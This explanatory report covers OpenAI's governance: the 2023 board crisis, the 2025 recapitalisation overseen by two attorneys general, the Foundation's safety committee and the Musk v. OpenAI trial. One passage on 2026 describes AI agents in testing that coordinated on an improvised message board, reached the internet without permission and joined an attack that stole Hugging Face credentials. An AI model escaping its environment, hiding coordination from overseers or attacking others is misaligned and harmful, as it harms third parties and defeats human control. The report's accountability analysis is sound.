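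6. Protect employees' money. OpenAI's board acted about two weeks before the share sale was due to close. Waiting would have left many employees with cash in hand and less reason to fear a fall in the company's value. If the danger is too urgent for that, the board could ask the buyers to honour their offer under a new chief executive.

7. Speak to the main funder, and arrange an alternative. Fifteen minutes was too little time for Microsoft to hear the board's reasons or consider supporting a successor. More notice would have increased the risk of a leak, especially as Nadella was close to Altman. A second supplier of money and computing power would have made Microsoft's support less important.

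8. Decide how much damage to accept. The directors should agree beforehand whether they would hold firm if a tenth of the staff left, or half, or nearly all. Otherwise they will have to settle the question during the crisis, while the chief executive's supporters try to divide them.

These steps take months, and everyone who knows about the plan could reveal it. The steps suit a gradual loss of trust better than an emergency in which a chief executive is about to release a dangerous system. The board might then do better to order a halt to the release first and decide about dismissal later.

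Careful preparation might not have saved OpenAI's board, because it could not have removed employees' equity or stopped Microsoft from hiring staff. The new board's reforms gave staff a safer way to report misconduct, but the published list included nothing to reduce the pressure from equity or Microsoft's hiring.

### Was the staff revolt a proper check?

On another reading, the board's power failed because the directors used it badly, and employees were right to stop them. Staff knew the company better than part-time directors did. They saw the board dismiss its chief executive without a hearing, appoint two interim replacements in three days and consider handing the company to a competitor. The WilmerHale review later confirmed the main faults in the process. The only board member with daily knowledge of the company concluded that the dismissal would destroy it, even though for a year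 he had wanted Altman removed.

Supporters of this reading can add that no shareholders could vote OpenAI's directors out. An attorney general might have intervened, but probably not within five days. The threat of mass resignation was the only check that could work in time.

This is a good argument against how the board acted, but it is less convincing as a defence of staff revolts. A useful check should be more likely to stop a bad decision than a good one, and the employees had not seen the evidence against Altman and would have had the same financial reasons to oppose a well-founded dismissal. If the board had prepared better, employees might have been more willing to accept a justified dismissal, but the pending share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them reasons to oppose it.

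The letter was not an independent judgment by the staff either. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one he asked her whether it was time to send the letter. Some employees may have signed because their managers and colleagues had. Former employees had less freedom to side with the board, because OpenAI's exit contracts penalised criticism.

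The revolt also went beyond correcting a hasty decision, because it removed three directors and brought Altman back before anyone had investigated him. Employees could have demanded that an outside firm examine the evidence within a few weeks, with a neutral interim chief executive in charge and the share sale protected until the firm reported. Shear had asked for the evidence himself, so he might have accepted this. By the time WilmerHale began work in December, Altman was already running the company, and a finding against him would have risked another revolt.

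## Changing the structure under the eye of attorneys general: OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation

The board that took over at OpenAI after November 2023 still had full legal power over the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that power. The nonprofit could give up control less freely than an ordinary parent company could sell a subsidiary, because charity law protected its assets and two state attorneys general could enforce that law in court.

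### Why a charity cannot simply give up control

Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders to bear the loss if it sells an asset too cheaply. Its directors hold its property for a stated purpose, so an underpriced sale takes money from the people the charity exists to help and gives it to private buyers. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was such an asset, and investors would have paid a great deal for it. Control was also the nonprofit's main means of making sure that AGI benefited humanity, so even at a fair price, the directors would have had to explain how the charity could pursue its mission without it.

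Delaware had authority because the nonprofit was incorporated there. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California had authority because the nonprofit operated and held assets there. The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI cites a state law that makes the attorney general mainly responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere.

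Some campaigners wanted California to go much further. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argues that the attorney general could require OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits. One member of the campaign valued those assets at more than $300 billion.

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring after obtaining a list of commitments, but neither formally approved it. The alternative was a lawsuit, which OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid while part of SoftBank's investment depended on completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. The attorneys general also had their own authority to protect, because they supervise charities and would lose most of their oversight of the business if the nonprofit gave up control of it.

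### How the plan changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned a conversion. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her office wanted to keep the mission ahead of investors' interests, preserve the nonprofit's control, and secure fair treatment for the nonprofit, in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

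OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have been a wealthy minority shareholder with no special say over AI.

In April 2025 a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and advocacy groups wrote an open letter to both attorneys general, comparing this plan with the existing structure. The coalition's later *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) sets out its main objections to the plan. PBC directors would at best have balanced the mission against shareholders' interests, and OpenAI had not promised to adopt the mission as the PBC's stated purpose. Only shareholders could have sued if the company ignored the mission.

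On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the business would still become a PBC and remove the caps on investors' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The coalition sent a second letter on 12 May because it thought the revised plan still gave away too much. OpenAI defended itself to Bonta's office that month, arguing in part that nonprofit control had driven away many potential investors. This explained why the company wanted new terms, but a charity also has to show that it receives enough for what it gives up.

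OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its memorandum on 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company beneath it is OpenAI Group PBC. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists among Bonta's gains a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, which it had reportedly threatened to leave.

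The table condenses the coalition's comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the result.

| Question | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
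| Can attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special share class called Class N, whose holder alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. Anthropic uses the same name for shares with almost no votes.

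Under the memorandum, the Foundation must also approve six kinds of change in writing:

- amending the PBC's governance guidelines
- changing the part of its charter that states the mission
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

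Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. The PBC's charter lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, so long as they remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that shareholders would use this power against directors who took the mission too seriously.

A vote to remove a director would be hard to win. The Foundation held 26% of the shares in October 2025 and Microsoft about 27%. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed the removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. The Foundation's ability to block a removal will shrink if new share issues dilute its stake. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could not install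 their own director.

The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock, and the memorandum does not forbid this. The Foundation would then lose its power over appointments and its six approval rights, because the memorandum grants them only while the Foundation holds that stock. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control, which requires notice to California, and the Foundation's directors would still have to justify the decision as serving the mission.

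### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

On most subjects, the directors of OpenAI Group have the ordinary PBC duty to balance the mission with other interests, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits or any other interest. Anthropic's purpose clause contains nothing this strict. If a test suggested that a model could help someone attack a power grid, an ordinary PBC board could weigh the danger against six months of lost sales, but OpenAI's board would have to ignore the lost sales, except perhaps where they would themselves damage the mission.

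A director who wants to release the model might make that argument. OpenAI has long held that it needs money and a technical lead to make AGI go well, so a board could present a commercial motive as concern for the mission. The rule also depends on what counts as safety and security, which the memorandum leaves largely undefined. The rule covers everything the Foundation's safety committee does, but Not For Private Gain criticised it for not clearly covering subjects such as lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

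The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model falls within the limits set by OpenAI's safety policy. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions. The attorneys general receive this contract, but OpenAI has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

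The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since before the recapitalisation. He may attend all meetings of the PBC board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the PBC's directors. Shortly after the deal, the committee had four members (Fortune, 2025). Kolter was then the only Foundation director who was not on the PBC board, so the other three must have sat on both boards.

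This committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can influence them only through the directors it elects. However, the Trust's trustees are more separate from their company, since none of them sits on the board they help choose.

The memorandum contains rules to address the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both must attend yearly training on their separate duties, given by outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer. The PBC board must have a majority of directors whom it judges to be independent, meaning that they are not managers or employees and have no interest that could compromise their judgment.

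The PBC must also give the Foundation free access to the staff, models and research it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A committee of part-time directors could use this term to get its own researchers and run its own tests.

### Notice, monitoring and enforcement

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a significant cut in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only once the notice contains all material facts. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal and charge reasonable costs to the Foundation.

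This gives the state warning of a proposal but no power to veto it. An attorney general who objected would have three weeks to negotiate or ask a court to intervene. By comparison, Delaware spent more than a year on the recapitalisation, and Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half.

Regular contact might make up for some of the haste. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff once a quarter. At least once a year, the PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission. Delaware law does not require PBCs to publish such a report.

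Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. The terms apply only to the two parties, so a member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken them would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act.

Delaware's statement contains nearly all the same terms, as the paragraph-by-paragraph comparison in Not For Private Gain (2026) shows. The main differences concern California's interests, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters.

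The PBC agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. These include a commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but it is not part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The coalition concluded that the commitment does not yet legally bind the company.

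### What the Foundation gained and what it gave up

The recapitalisation valued OpenAI at about $500 billion and gave the Foundation shares worth about $130 billion. According to Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026), Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion.

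The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would take average growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, which might influence the committee that decides whether to hold back a model.

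In exchange, the Foundation lost its right to all profits above investors' caps. OpenAI never disclosed all of those caps, so the table assumes that investors and employees could together receive at most $490 billion. The Foundation, with its reported 2% share, would then have received $10 billion alongside them and every dollar after the first $500 billion. The table compares this with a 26% share and leaves out the warrant.

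| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $8 billion | $104 billion |
| $662 billion | $172 billion | $172 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.51 trillion | $780 billion |

On these figures, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI pays out up to about $662 billion, and worse above that. At $3 trillion, the change moves $1.73 trillion from the Foundation to private shareholders. To make up that loss, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake to about 84%.

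If the caps had been high enough for investors and employees to collect $1.96 trillion, the nonprofit's share of the same $3 trillion would have been $1.04 trillion, equal to a stake of about 35%. A modest warrant might then be fair compensation. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing the caps and the terms of the warrant.

OpenAI introduced the caps for the case in which AGI produced extraordinary wealth, and in the exchange the charity gave up most of its claim to that wealth. A defender of the exchange can argue that profits in the trillions may never arrive, while the 26% stake has value now, and the Foundation has already committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The coalition would welcome the new stake only if, on OpenAI's own projections, it was worth about as much as the old rights, which the coalition thought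 unlikely.

The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, including the option of keeping it off the market. It can now stop an AGI system only by using its approval rights over safety and security or by replacing the PBC's directors.

### Whether the Foundation's control is real

Critics object first to the overlap between the two boards. According to the website *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company a year after the deal, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC board. The other two would need the votes of four of those nine for the Foundation to dismiss anyone. The nine would in effect be voting on whether their own management of the company had served the mission. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that it "was never realistic" to expect such a board to put the mission ahead of profits.

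Some directors also have business interests that depend on OpenAI. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with it. He and Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor chairs both boards and runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. These interests weaken the claim that most of the board is independent, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

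Taylor's testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit may be better evidence for the critics. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The deal was supposed to make the Foundation a check on the PBC's safety decisions. If Taylor, its chair, sees it mainly as a grantmaker, it may not look hard for problems.

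*OpenAI Report Card* sometimes claims too much, as when it accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. The memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so different wording in other documents would not change the directors' duties. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission after the recapitalisation.

The coalition had campaigned against the restructuring and still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but it judged the result "a substantial improvement over OpenAI's original restructuring proposal". Under the original plan, the nonprofit could not have chosen any directors or blocked a model's release. The coalition also pointed out that attorneys general can now act if the Foundation keeps directors who undermine the mission, or if its committee allows the release of a dangerous model for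 commercial reasons.

These judgments are compatible, because the critics compare the result with what a charity ought to have and the coalition compared it with what OpenAI first proposed. The Foundation has substantial legal powers, particularly over releases, but they are much less useful if the people who hold them see the company as their main responsibility. Nobody outside OpenAI can replace those people without going to court.

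### The terms in use during 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers have already decided, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed or why.

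The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. In May, AI agents in OpenAI's training environment began exchanging messages on an improvised board and found ways to reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

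The power to halt a release did not help here, because OpenAI was still training and testing the models. The committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded safer tests if it had known about the earlier escapes. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance in September. The table gives its findings on the most important terms, plus one later appointment.

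| Term | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety decisions consider only the mission | "Potentially noncompliant", because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| Free staff and resources for the Foundation | "Potentially noncompliant"; no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC |
| Majority of independent PBC directors | "Potentially noncompliant"; Altman is the only manager, but most directors have ties to OpenAI's business |
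| Second director on the Foundation's board alone | Met in September, about six weeks before the deadline |
| Annual public report | None by September; the first was due around the end of October |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event had required it |

The campaigners who reached the verdict "potentially noncompliant" lacked access to the contracts and committee papers. The evidence on resources is still fairly strong. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive, and nobody had identified any full-time staff who worked for the safety committee. The evidence on the mission-only rule is weaker, because a company can fail to contain its models through incompetence, without any director having put profit first.

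Paul Christiano's appointment met the deadline. The AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, so he can question technical staff closely. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he must stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined as directors in July. They sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

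The attorneys general had meanwhile begun to use their powers. California opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware served its own subpoena a year after letting the restructuring go ahead, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

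On 16 November Bonta announced a lawsuit against both the Foundation and the PBC. He accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, and of obstructing his investigation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

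If that is true, the meetings and information that OpenAI promised in 2025 had not given the state a clear view of the company. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also have used against an AI company that had never been a charity. Under the memorandum, he could also ask the San Francisco court to enforce a particular promise, such as the annual report or the Foundation's right to staff, without having to prove that OpenAI endangered the public.

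## Enforcing a founding promise in court: Musk v. OpenAI

While the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI, Elon Musk was asking a court to enforce its original promise. Musk had helped found and fund OpenAI, then left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether he was right.

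### Who can sue on a charity's behalf

The law gives only a few kinds of people standing to sue a charity, because the beneficiaries are often too large or vague a group to bring a case, and courts fear that charities would spend their money on lawyers if anybody could sue. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, set out California's rules in a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

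- The attorney general can sue, and until 1964 nobody else in California could.
- Trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity can sue as well. The state's supreme court allowed this in 1964, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to the attorney general.
- A donor can sue if the gift created a charitable trust, meaning that the recipient must use the money for a particular charitable purpose. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the university had failed to fill with a qualified person.
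- Members of the public generally cannot sue. Twelve former OpenAI employees who criticised the company in April 2025 could only offer the court their views on Musk's case.

Musk could have established standing more easily if he had still been a director. Gonzalez Rogers noted that he had left OpenAI years earlier, so his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. The case therefore depended on the terms of his gifts. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" does, even though research is already part of the hospital's work.

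Whether Musk's donations had created a trust therefore affected both his right to sue and the strength of his case. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the judge strongly indicated that she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's business from leaving the nonprofit's control if they had. If they had not, Musk would have no standing, and his case would end without a ruling on the restructuring. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from choosing to convert.

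OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any right to sue by paying through intermediaries. Much of his money went through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers take ownership of a gift and then usually pay the charity that the donor suggests. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because the funds had followed Musk's advice. She added that accepting it would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

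### What Musk gave and what he claimed

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the January ruling. This included $12.7 million for office rent and quarterly payments of $5 million. He paid almost $10 million of the rent after he left the board. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put the total at about $44 million.

Musk testified that his gifts had two conditions: OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit, and its technology had to be open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. He had no signed agreement with OpenAI containing these conditions. His lawyers relied instead on messages from 2015, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and said he did not want to fund something that went in the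 wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely.

Musk's main claims rested on different legal theories.

| Claim | Musk's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave money for an open-source nonprofit, and OpenAI's leaders used it to build a closed, for-profit company | Too late |
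| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI and its leaders unfairly kept the benefit of his gifts after breaking an implied agreement | Too late |
| Fraud | Altman and Brockman promised to keep the nonprofit structure while secretly planning to abandon it | Not part of the trial |
| Constructive fraud | They owed him a special duty under the trust and misled him | Not part of the trial |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Microsoft knew about the breach and helped by investing | Failed with the charitable trust claim |

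Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) gives a figure of $134 billion. Either sum is thousands of times what he gave, because he was claiming the defendants' gains rather than the return of his money. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

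Musk did not ask for the money to go to the nonprofit until April 2026, shortly before the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI complained of a "legal ambush". But the change made the remedy fit the claim, since a charitable trust exists to serve its purpose, not to enrich the donor.

### The 2017 quarrel over control

OpenAI's defence drew heavily on events in 2017, when the founders realised that donations would not pay for AGI. Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it, and the others refused. He also proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that his car company would fund it.

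On 20 September 2017 Musk told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Brockman gave a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk.

In private notes from November 2017, which came out through the lawsuit, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would be a lie if they converted three months later. He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from" Musk by converting it without him. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018, and OpenAI announced its capped-profit company 13 months later.

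The notes are good evidence that Brockman doubted the assurances Musk was receiving, but weaker evidence of a settled plan to deceive Musk, because they record the founders' uncertainty as they tried to escape his control. In September, Brockman had written of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". But he was also thinking about money, and in the same entry he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. According to Musk's lawyers, Brockman's stake in OpenAI eventually reached $30 billion.

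OpenAI's lawyers used the quarrel to argue that Musk had supported a for-profit company and objected only when he could not run it. This made it harder for him to say that nonprofit status had been a fixed condition of his gifts. He could answer that he had insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Even if he wanted control for himself, that would not show that OpenAI had kept its promise or used charitable money properly.

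The defendants also argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and that OpenAI had spent the money years before he sued. They pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company had made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. They accused Musk, who had founded xAI in 2023, of trying to hurt a competitor. They also said he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. This defence can defeat a claim if the person making it has behaved badly in the same matter.

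### From the first filing to the trial

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that case and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August. In November he asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting while the case continued.

The judge refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction in March 2025, finding that he "has not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", according to Fortune (2025). She called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up" but offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit in April. The judge's warning, as well as pressure from the attorneys general, may have influenced OpenAI's decision in May to give up its plan to end nonprofit control.

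Musk continued with the case, and in August 2025 the judge dismissed his racketeering claims and let OpenAI pursue counterclaims against him. OpenAI alleged that he had tried to disrupt its fundraising with misleading attacks and a "sham bid" for the company, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

OpenAI and Microsoft then asked the judge to decide the main claims without a trial. On 15 January 2026, she refused on the most important ones. At that stage she had to read disputed evidence in Musk's favour, so she was deciding only that a jury could reasonably agree with him. On Microsoft's role, she cited an early 2018 email in which its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered "if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become a closed,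 for-profit one.

When the trial began on 27 April 2026, only the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained against OpenAI and its leaders. Jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, including accounts of Altman's dismissal in 2023 (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*). They heard little about whether OpenAI's technology was safe. The judge remarked that a court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial", and she repeatedly kept lawyers from presenting evidence on AI safety because the case concerned the use of charitable assets.

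### The question that ended the case

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. For fraud in California, the limit is three years from when the injured person discovered, or should have discovered, the wrong. The jury had to consider the same period for breach of charitable trust, so Musk needed to show that he could not have known of the breach before August 2021. Under the January ruling, the limit for unjust enrichment was two years, which moved the date to August 2022.

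Musk said he discovered the breach around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced in January 2023. The defence pointed to much earlier warnings.

| Date | What Musk knew or received |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Began to suspect that he was "being swindled", as he later testified, and stopped his quarterly gifts |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company; he did not reply |
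| March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement; he asked OpenAI to state that he had no financial interest |
| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and made his last payment |

Musk's best reply was that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him only part of what it was doing. Altman's 2019 message said that investors "should never expect a profit". It did not mention that they could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any excess, or that OpenAI was moving almost all its technology and staff to the new company. Microsoft alone could eventually collect $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on its next $2 billion, and at least $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023.

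The public remark in September 2020 was especially damaging. If the three-year limitations period began then, it ended in September 2023, five months before Musk's first lawsuit and eleven months before the federal one. The period began once he knew, or should have known, the facts behind his claim, even if he did not know every figure.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict form contained eight questions, beginning with the time limit. According to the legal publisher Exlitem, the jurors answered "yes" when asked whether the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust claim, and again for the unjust enrichment claim. The form's instructions were then to skip the questions about whether anyone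 had done wrong. The jurors did not say which of the early warnings had started the limitations period.

The jury's verdict was advisory, so the judge had to make the decision. She adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She said a short written ruling would follow.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Decoder's article reports only this announcement, although its headline says he "appeals". An appeal over when he learned of the breach would be difficult, because appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on questions of fact. If he won on timing, another court would probably still have to decide the claims themselves.

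### What the verdict left undecided

The jury found that these claims came too late. OpenAI and Microsoft kept their money, Altman and Brockman kept their jobs, and OpenAI kept its new structure. Both sides responded with claims that the jury had not found to be true. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

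Nobody has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI broke its terms. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls a verdict on a time limit "a statement about timing, not purpose". The verdict also does not settle whether the October 2025 recapitalisation kept the founding promise. Most of the conduct in Musk's case took place years earlier, and the attorneys general never formally approved the deal.

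The verdict does not stop either attorney general from enforcing OpenAI's charitable purpose, because neither was a party to the case. The jury also did not consider Musk's antitrust claims or OpenAI's claims against him, which the judge had postponed to a later phase.

Her ruling on donors may matter more to other charities than the verdict does. She held that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, even if the donor paid through an intermediary. Other courts may find her reasoning useful, but a federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind them.

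There is a reasonable case for deciding the matter on timing, because deadlines push people to sue before others come to depend on the new arrangement. By 2026 investors had put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and thousands of people had built careers there. Unwinding the company would have hurt many people who had nothing to do with the promises of 2017. But in a charity case, the public also loses when someone misses the deadline. The public was supposed to benefit from OpenAI's original promise and could never have sued to enforce it.

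### Writing a promise that somebody can enforce

Founders and donors can avoid much of this uncertainty if they settle three things before the money arrives.

The first is a written gift condition that the charity itself signs, even if the money will pass through an intermediary. A promise to "remain a nonprofit" would be too vague, because OpenAI, Inc. remained one while almost all its technology and staff moved to a company that investors partly owned. A better condition would forbid the charity to transfer most of its technology or staff, or to license its best models exclusively, without the consent of an agreed-upon outsider. It would also have to define "open source", because OpenAI's 2015 charter promised openness only "when applicable".

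The agreement should also state what happens after a breach. OpenAI had already spent Musk's money, so returning unspent gifts would have achieved little. In the UCLA case, the gift would have gone to another medical school if the university failed to meet the conditions. Donors could similarly require the lab to give another charity a share of its technology, or of any stake it received in exchange.

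The agreement also needs a named enforcer. Musk had to argue about standing for well over a year, and his own AI company gave OpenAI an easy way to question his motives. An independent charity would be more credible, particularly if it had no investments in AI and had a fund to pay its lawyers. Musk learned of OpenAI's changes mainly through selective messages and public announcements, so the charity would need a right to see major contracts. OpenAI's board might have objected that the charity could harass it with lawsuits. The parties could address this by letting the charity sue only over events listed in the agreement.

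Finally, the agreement should address the time limit for going to court. It could require the charity to send formal notice of each listed event, with the relevant contracts attached, and set a separate time limit for each one. Under such a rule, the charity would have had to fully explain the 2019 transfer of technology and staff and the 2020 exclusive licence. With a three-year limit, the enforcer would have had until about 2022 to challenge the transfer and 2023 to challenge the licence. The parties could also sign an agreement to pause the time limit while they negotiated, though state law may restrict how long they can extend it.

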